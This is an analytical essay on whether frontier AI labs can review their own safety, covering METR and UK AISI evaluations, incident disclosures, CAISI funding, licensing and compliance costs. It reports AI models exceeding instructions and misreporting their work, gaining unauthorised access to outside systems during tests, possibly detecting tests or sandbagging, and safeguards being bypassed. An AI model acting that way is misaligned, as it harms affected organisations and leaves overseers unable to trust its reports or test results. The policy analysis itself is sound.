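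OpenAI gave up something valuable when it canceled the debut of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and no regulator had ordered it to. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less inclined than before to give up on hard tasks, and that the company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In August, OpenAI had also paused parts of its work on a model called Astra after internal tests showed large advances in coding and hacking ability, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

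This is evidence in the companies' favor, but the known faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were ones customers would have noticed. Customers don't want to pay for an assistant that goes beyond its instructions and then misreports what it did. As with accidents under Responsible Care, the company's interests matched the public's.

Anthropic is a harder test because some of its safeguards protect outsiders but make its products less useful to customers. In the autumn, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, accused the company of drifting from its safety mission. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block so much legitimate research that competitors advertise their own looser filters. He added that restricting the release of Mythos had probably erased much of Anthropic's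 lead of several months.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises the labs, accepted that these choices were costly but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Even so, marketing does not easily explain a decision to annoy biologists who were paying customers.

Good intentions did not make Anthropic's filters reliable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report in August 2026. The same report raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself. Still, the public depended on the company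 to find the problem and disclose it.

### An argument over OpenAI's framework

A published safety framework gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to, but its value depends on who interprets it. This became clear in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had added safety training, automated monitoring and limits on access to the most advanced abilities.

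The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, the company may have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

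*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

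The critics disputed both the reading and the facts. Calvin wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks without help. OpenAI itself said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group.

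As of 10 February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI may have been right about what the rule was meant to say, but the company had written the rule, clarified it in the document that accompanied the release, and then judged whether its own exception applied. Caputo found in 2024 that OpenAI's leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group, that its membership changed every year, and that the framework gave members no protection against removal. OpenAI may have changed these terms since. A court or an outside auditor, with no product to launch, could have chosen between the two readings.

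Companies can also rewrite a framework they find inconvenient. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop development if it could not show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz called the replacement "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

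Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility, which is partly reasonable, since a threshold written for one generation of models may measure the wrong thing in the next. The company's other explanation weakens the case for self-review more. Thomas quotes Anthropic as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", which amounts to admitting that a firm's rivals partly decide how strict its internal review can be.

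### What METR found

Anthropic has let outsiders check some of its reasoning about risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with a review by other Anthropic staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR (2026) also examined the company's February 2026 report on the risks of AI automating its own research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic was to revise the text. Its own reviewers had evidently let through gaps in the argument that an outsider could see.

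The next review came out in October. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that this was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

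If a company's review finds that a model is low risk because its abilities are limited, a more capable successor may not be low risk, even if the company's procedures are no worse than before.

METR's reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an ordinary reader would have been too reassured. But METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called its own review "relatively lightweight".

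METR did a more thorough review in November, for which four of its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A company's critics need to know about disagreements over whether its models have crossed a warning threshold, but a company that reviews only itself has little reason to publicise them.

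### Incidents that surfaced late

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company discovered only while gathering transcripts to send to METR in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case of similar or worse severity.

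Both sides can cite this episode. The company was in the best position to investigate, because no outsider could easily have searched 481 million internal transcripts. But seven months after the event, an outsider's request for evidence exposed a gap in the company's first investigation.

OpenAI also left others uninformed. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one of the company's agents breached an Australian health data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not learn of it until September. X-Risk Daily reported that officials were also caught by surprise in July, when an agent under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later slowed its development work while it overhauled its research and training systems.

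Reporting deadlines would fix only part of this, because a company that searches less for incidents has fewer to report. California's 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so it would not have started in January for something Anthropic found in August.

### Payment, access and consequences

Gujarat's experience shows why it matters how AI evaluators are funded. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic, however, will directly pay the consulting firm Accenture to be an "embedded evaluator" with access to Anthropic's staff and systems. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic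 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms with other significant business at a lab should not serve as its embedded evaluator.

The terms differ considerably, even within one company.

| Reviewer of Anthropic | Who funds the review | What the reviewer sees | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2026 review | METR's donors | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
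| METR, November 2026 review | METR's donors | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact private information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Six METR staff, arrangement announced in October 2026 | METR's donors | Nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team | No veto over published risk analysis |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Reporting standards still unsettled |

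Accenture's people may do honest work, but who pays them could still affect it. Many of the Gujarat auditors might have done honest work if someone else had paid them. AI developers could pay into a common fund and let a third party assign the assessor. This would be harder than in Gujarat because far fewer organisations can do the work, and the third party would need enough independence to assign an assessor the developer dislikes.

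Reviewers can depend on a company for access as well as money. METR cannot do its work without Anthropic's cooperation, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that access remains at the company's discretion. The terms for the six embedded staff, which Kanehiro Akinai (2026) described in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, remove Anthropic's veto over what METR publishes about risk but do not stop the company from ending the arrangement.

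Giving a reviewer access is less useful if nobody can check the reviewer's work. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's November work on the speed of Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this made the findings harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, and the second is a safety reason, but readers can't tell how much each one mattered. A regulator or a second assessor could read the full version under a duty of confidentiality, which would protect the secrets without letting the company decide who may check the conclusion.

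Even good evidence changes little if a bad result has no consequences. Responsible Care had no working penalty, while Gujarat's worst polluters faced a regulator that could punish them. Legal liability may push companies to disclose risks. In its recent filing to sell shares, Anthropic told investors that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Anthropic had admitted to many of its problems before, but a company can be sued for leaving a serious risk out of a securities filing.

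Internal safety reviewers also need to be able to deliver bad news. Caputo proposes that a lab's board ratify their appointment, that managers not be free to remove them, and that their funding not depend on the company's growth. These protections would have helped Boeing's representatives, who had a public duty but relied on Boeing for their careers.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his view that the problem goes deeper than particular rules or laws, to the companies' culture. His view is a fair warning against expecting an audit requirement to solve the problem, since a company that wants to satisfy only the letter of a rule usually can. But culture is the hardest part of a company for outsiders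 to see. Boeing's survey measured part of its culture two years before the first crash. A similar survey of AI safety staff, with the answers going to someone other than their managers, would cost very little.

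## Can outsiders judge a frontier model?

Many people who distrust a company's own review also doubt that outsiders could do better. A reviewer who lacks the developer's knowledge, staff and access might approve whatever the company presents, or hold back a good model out of ignorance. METR found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning about risk, so outsiders can at least check a developer's argument. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is harder, because evaluators can test for particular abilities and behaviour but not for safety as a whole.

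### What a test can show

In an evaluation, testers give a model a task under set conditions and record what it does. If the model breaks into a simulated network, the testers know it has that ability, at least under those conditions. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it too little time or poor tools. The think tank IFP notes that testers have to experiment to find the setup that brings out a model's best performance. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to learn whether it failed because the question was flawed.

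Some successful test results are also misleading. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was correct, so they could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

Tests can also miss rare bad behaviour. If a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 test runs, testers can be 95 percent confident, by a standard statistical rule, that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000. If people use the model a million times a day, that could still mean up to about 3,000 incidents a day.

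Even this modest conclusion assumes that the test runs resemble real use. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test breaks this assumption, and running more tests does not help because the model will pass them all. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell cited research suggesting that training might encourage advanced models to behave this way. A model could also deliberately fail a test of dangerous skills, but it can't complete a break-in that is beyond its abilities, so test recognition weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones.

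### The UK's hardest hacking test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to block a model, but its tests have produced alarming results. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

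AISI has since tested other models on a harder network, Zero Energy, which it spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research, and AISI did not plant a weakness in it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI expected no public model to succeed in 2026.

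The models started without passwords and had to recover an administrator's encoded password in the research network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* give the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
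| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, and to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days.

The test had important limits, most of which AISI listed itself. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords. The network had automated defences, but no security staff to notice an intruder. A router setup mistake that AISI's review had missed also let the models reach internal servers from the start. The results are therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network once they have a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside or evade a good security team.

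The size of the jump also depends on the test. In AISI's results, the success rate went from 0 to 100 percent. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports a smaller rise between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on tasks involving real software and hardware: from 14 to 63 percent on easy tasks, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved an "elite" task. Both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the labels don't reliably show which tasks are difficult for a model. A law that set its threshold at "hard" tasks would have the same problem.

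AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, shortly before OpenAI released the model, and published the results on 1 December. The results supported the "critical" cyber rating that OpenAI had already given both Astra models. They could not show whether the release was safe, because AISI had switched off safeguards that the public version has.

Testers have to examine those safeguards separately, and they can miss weaknesses. In late 2025 AISI reported that it could get round the protections of every system it had tested, although finding a general method now took several hours instead of minutes, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers got round them within days of the model's launch.

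### What drug approval relies on

An approval system needs much more than one good hacking test. Carpenter and Ezell listed the conditions that make approval workable for drugs and asked whether frontier AI met them. The table's last column applies these conditions to the situation in December 2026.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators can say what the product is | A molecule stays the same after approval | Partly met: developers and users can retrain a model or give it new tools |
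| Regulators know which firms to watch | A sponsor must apply for each drug | Mostly met for the largest developers, but not for everyone who alters an open-weight model |
| Tests measure known risks | Trials count known injuries, such as liver damage | Partly met for hacking, poorly for rare disasters and deception by the model |
| Regulators can see the testing | Companies must register experimental drugs | In the United States, only if the developer agrees |
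| Regulators can see development | A drug is hard to sell in secret | Partly met: large training runs need huge data centres, but later changes are easy to hide |
| Other institutions help to enforce the rules | Doctors, hospitals and insurers control use | Few exist |

GPT-6.2 Astra's name suggests a modest update, but it finished Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time its predecessor needed. A rule that exempted updates to an approved model could have missed this improvement, so the difficulty of defining the product matters in practice. Building the test took five months and was the expensive part, but repeating it for every update need not cost much. AISI's 12 runs would have cost roughly $2,000 at the median price.

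Carpenter and Ezell thought the lack of good risk measures was perhaps the most important obstacle to judging models as regulators judge drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing frontier models much like aircraft designs. The regulator would write a list of specific requirements, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. This would give outsiders something definite to check, but *Certified Safe* includes writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments among the proposal's main challenges.

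AI may never have risk data as good as those for drugs, but regulation partly creates several of the other conditions. The FDA can see drug trials because the law requires companies to register them, and regulated firms set up departments that produce the records regulators need. When federal drug regulation began in 1906, officials could inspect medicines and remove them only after they went on sale. Trial methods and legal powers then developed together over decades. Drug regulation still doesn't fully meet its own conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

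Carpenter and Ezell therefore took the obstacles as a reason to experiment with lighter rules first, and did not conclude that approval could never work. They also saw the danger in this approach, since regulators will have no chance to learn from the first serious failure if it is a catastrophe.

### CAISI's capacity

The American government has the expertise to test frontier models, but only on a small scale. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agency had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, which makes it easier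 to find out what a model can do.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. IFP adds half of a two-year federal loan, for a total of about $15 million. It estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 employees and leave nothing for computing. By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

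AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer. Its budget is almost six or about eight times as large, depending on whether the loan counts. Transformer also notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that AISI's larger budget helps it find weaknesses, though companies may leave out some of what the government told them.

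More money for CAISI would not be hard to find. IFP estimated in May that CAISI needed $26 million a year for a basic service and $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, to do everything the administration had asked of it. The White House has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a House bill that would provide $20 million a year, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Recruitment may be a tighter limit than funding because industry pays so well. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested bringing experts into government for short tours of duty.

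CAISI also lacks independence, which more money would not fix. The White House removed one director after four days in April, and his successor resigned within months. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent head. Former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of this change expect it to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. More influence is possible, since Transformer found that CAISI's tests had little effect on the decision to take Fable and Mythos offline. But if reviewers work for the president's staff, political appointees may soften or suppress their findings even when they judge a model correctly.

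Outsiders would struggle to notice if this happened. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it a month later, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. It later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

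### Should review wait for better science?

Some opponents of regulation argue that governments should wait because the tests are weak. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz argued that lawmakers should first understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

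Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the best-known reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, but they draw the opposite conclusion for process rules because these help produce the missing evidence.

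"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" makes 15 proposals, including registration of frontier models, incident reporting and independent risk assessment. It argues that without such duties, companies control much of the evidence and have reasons to limit it. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's warning may later help someone who sues. Governments may therefore wait a long time if they hold off until the evidence improves.

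Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. They point out that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list ties that five of its 17 authors had to AI companies. These ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute it. Not all sceptics simply want delay, either. Lofgren, who had objected to SB 1047 for lack of evidence, said in 2026 that she would have supported raising CAISI's budget to $100 million, which suggests that she sincerely wanted more evidence.

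"Mandatory review" can mean either a process rule or a substantive one. A law that makes developers submit to outside tests and publish the results is a process rule. It becomes substantive if it also lets officials block the release. The immaturity of the science is a fair objection to giving officials that power, but a poor reason to oppose testing. Casper and colleagues probably worry too little about the burden on developers, though. Registration only requires paperwork, but a serious outside assessment takes time and gives outsiders access to a company's most valuable secrets.

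A stronger objection is that a weak test with legal force may be worse than no test. Regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, but Carpenter and Ezell note that the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers likewise look mainly for dangers someone has already imagined.

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a dangerous ability and that a test detects half of the dangerous models. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 5 percent, which is useful. If models learn to recognise the test and it detects only a tenth of the dangerous ones, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9 percent. A hospital that then relaxed its own precautions because the model had passed would probably be less safe than before.

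The harm a weak test does depends on what the law lets people do with a pass. A developer would gain a great deal from an easy test if it could use a pass as a defence in court or advertise the model as certified safe. If the law instead required testers to publish what they tried and under what conditions, as AISI did with Zero Energy, customers and rival experts could judge the result for themselves. Companies also reassure the public about models that no outsider has tested, so a law against weak tests would not remove false assurance.

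Current tests suit some legal powers better than others. AISI has shown it can produce the kind of evidence officials would need if they could block a model only after finding a specific danger. Under a licence that required proof of safety, the developer would have to show that no serious danger exists, which no amount of testing can do. Officials would have to decide how much testing was enough, with little science to guide them. But the power to block a model depends on examiners finding the danger, and an agency with a few dozen staff would let many models through because it had not had time to examine them.

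## Would licensing protect the biggest firms or help China?

Even a reviewer with good tests and enough staff could damage the AI market, because companies would have to pay for compliance and wait for decisions. Critics say small developers would then lose ground to large ones, and American developers to Chinese ones.

### Stigler and the "moat"

Some economists have long suspected that regulation benefits big companies. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase in the article.

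Stigler argued that an industry may prefer rules that keep newcomers out to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while such rules let existing firms keep the gains. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Federal licences for trucking firms became steadily scarcer while freight traffic grew, despite more than 5,000 applications a year.

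Rules that seem to protect the public can also serve a competitor. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to carrying 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railroad stations and so competed with the railroads. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds, a difference that road damage could not explain.

Critics of AI licensing made a similar accusation in 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the idea at a Senate hearing. The free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* that licensing was easy for him to support because OpenAI was already established and had billions of dollars behind it. The group expected compliance costs to discourage new companies and give startups a reason to stay small. The effect on competitors would be the same even if Altman was entirely sincere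 about safety.

OpenAI's later conduct does not fit the accusation well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the company asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government in March 2025, and that Altman told senators two months later that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". A company that saw licensing as its main protection from competitors would probably have kept asking for it. More broadly, according to the economics publication ProMarket (2021), industries oppose new regulation too often for Stigler's theory to explain how regulation begins.

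Capture may be a bigger danger once a law exists. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that dominant technology companies promote their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that rivals with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to comply. His example is California's 2018 consumer privacy law, which legislators rushed through to head off a ballot measure, using some language from industry lobbyists. Large companies could absorb its costs more easily than small ones. Frontier AI laws carry some of this risk because they require the kind of safety frameworks that the biggest labs were already writing.

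How closely an AI licence would resemble the old airline licences depends on what officials would have to decide. The airline board asked whether the public needed another carrier, which invited existing airlines to say no. An AI licence based on specific safety tests would give competitors less to argue about. A vague standard such as "safe enough" would again let existing firms argue against new ones, particularly if the agency relied on people from the largest labs to interpret it.

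### One bill, three companies

Americans for Prosperity (2026) told Congress that large firms may be able to absorb the cost of state AI rules but that small firms and new entrants cannot. Its reasoning is sound when the cost does not depend on a company's size. For example, a hypothetical $5 million a year for an audit, the paperwork and the staff to handle them would take up a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's.

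| Company's yearly revenue | Compliance bill as a share of revenue | Heavier duties under the California, New York and Illinois laws |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | Exempt |
| $501 million | 1% | Apply if it trains a model above 10^26 operations |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | Apply if it trains a model above 10^26 operations |

The cost would be 1,000 times heavier for the smallest company than for the largest, and could easily put the smallest out of business. But the three state laws would not impose that cost on it, and the FRONTIER Act also sets lighter duties for smaller developers. Stigler himself expected small firms to have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

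The revenue threshold creates a smaller problem. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue takes on the whole $5 million bill at once. If it keeps 10 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million in sales to cover the cost. This might discourage a company that is barely growing, but a successful AI startup could add that much in sales within months.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a computing-power threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may lack the means to comply. The revenue test in the American laws protects against this. Europe's safety duties start at 10^25 operations with no revenue test, so Ball's objection applies more strongly there.

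Unlike any of these laws, a licence would make a company wait for approval before releasing a model. A startup with one model and enough cash for a year would spend a sixth of that cash during a 60-day review, before it could sell anything. A large competitor under the same review would still be selling its previous model. Reviewing small companies first would help by shortening their wait, but waiving the fee would not help much.

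Banking gives some evidence for both sides. Abiri, who favours stronger AI regulation, acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, burdened small banks disproportionately. He cites research in which 90 percent of them reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages or credit lines. But Britain's financial regulator set up a "sandbox" in which companies could test new products under supervision, and those that took part raised 15 percent more funding and were 50 percent more likely to raise any capital. Promising companies may have been more likely to get in, which could explain part of the difference, but a regulator's attention can evidently help a small firm convince investors.

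Exempting small companies also has a price, because a dangerous model does the same damage whatever its developer earns.

### The trouble with published weights

Developers of open-weight models have a stronger objection to review than small developers in general. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can give reviewers access, fix the problems they find and release the model gradually. It can also pass a review partly because of its safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons. Ball points out that once the weights are public, users can remove such safeguards, often with very little computing power, and the developer usually cannot monitor how the model is used. A reviewer would therefore have to judge the most dangerous version someone could make of an open model, so the same written standard would be harder for it to meet.

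Recalls are even less suitable, because nobody can withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, other developers built many models from it. A licensing agency would have to decide whether each altered copy needed a new application. If so, every hobbyist who retrained a model would need official permission. Otherwise, somebody could strip the safeguards from an approved model and publish the result legally.

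Licensing could affect competition well beyond the companies the law covers. Startups often build products on open models because they cannot afford to train their own. Abiri cites Stanford figures showing that 66 percent of the foundation models released in 2023 were open, up from 44 percent the year before. If only closed models could pass review, these startups would have to buy access from the largest labs, even though they would be far too small to need a licence themselves.

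That is a serious cost, but the stricter treatment reflects a difference in risk. Ball thought in April 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added danger, but that this could change with the next generation. Lawmakers could limit the damage to competition by restricting publication only when tests find a specific dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, so that most open models would need no permission.

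### Where the $600 billion came from

Industry groups also estimate what regulation costs the whole economy. The best-known estimate, $600 billion, comes from CCIA, which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) divides the estimate into two parts. The smaller is a saving of $39 billion, or 3 percent, on the roughly $1.3 trillion that the federal government spends on professional services in a decade. CCIA assumed that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive, and that overriding state AI laws would increase AI use by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives the 3 percent.

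The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and CCIA's method for estimating it is flawed. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimated that AI would make the American economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035 than it would be without AI. CCIA added this gain to the official forecast for each year, called the result the economy with preemption, and counted 17.3 percent of the difference as federal revenue. It therefore credited preemption with AI's entire contribution to growth, as if state laws would otherwise reduce that contribution to zero.

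Arnon had based the speed of adoption on earlier technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing, and the gain did not depend on Congress overriding state laws. His "very preliminary" estimate was that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. Deficits and tax revenue are different measures, but it is hard to believe that removing state laws would raise more money than AI as a whole.

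CCIA's own assumptions produce a much smaller number than the one it published. CCIA assumed that federal contractors' use of AI would increase by 20 percent. If preemption increased AI's effect on tax revenue by the same percentage, it would bring in about $112 billion. With the procurement savings, the total would be $151 billion, a quarter of the published figure. Even this total depends on the 20 percent assumption, for which CCIA gave no evidence.

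The estimate had also more than doubled in six months. The same economist, Trevor Wagener, had made the earlier calculation in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Federal procurement savings | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra economic output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
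| Extra federal tax revenue | Up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total rose because CCIA used a different growth forecast and let the gains build up from year to year, not because it found that state laws were doing more harm. CCIA called the November figure conservative because it used the lowest of four leading growth forecasts, but a low forecast doesn't make it cautious to credit all the predicted growth from AI to preemption.

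Conflicting state rules could still slow AI down. CCIA describes companies delaying products while they add features for particular states, and insurers refusing to cover the legal risk. These costs are plausible, but nobody has shown that they are close to $600 billion.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cost forecasts for regulations have often been too high, even when regulators made them. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecasts for 25 rules, most of them on pollution or workplace safety, with later measurements of their actual costs. The paper counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 percent of it or within the forecast's own margin of error.

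| | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the rule | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Technology explains part of this. Power companies found cheaper ways to cut sulphur dioxide than expected, partly because they learned to burn more low-sulphur coal in old boilers. Early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. An AI company's third audit might likewise cost far less than its first, once the records and software are in place.

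Some rules cost less than forecast because they achieved less than planned. If half the factories ignore a rule, its total cost falls, and so does its benefit. The main American environmental and workplace agencies did not consistently overestimate or underestimate cost per unit. Supporters of AI review therefore can't assume that a rule that works as intended will cost less than expected.

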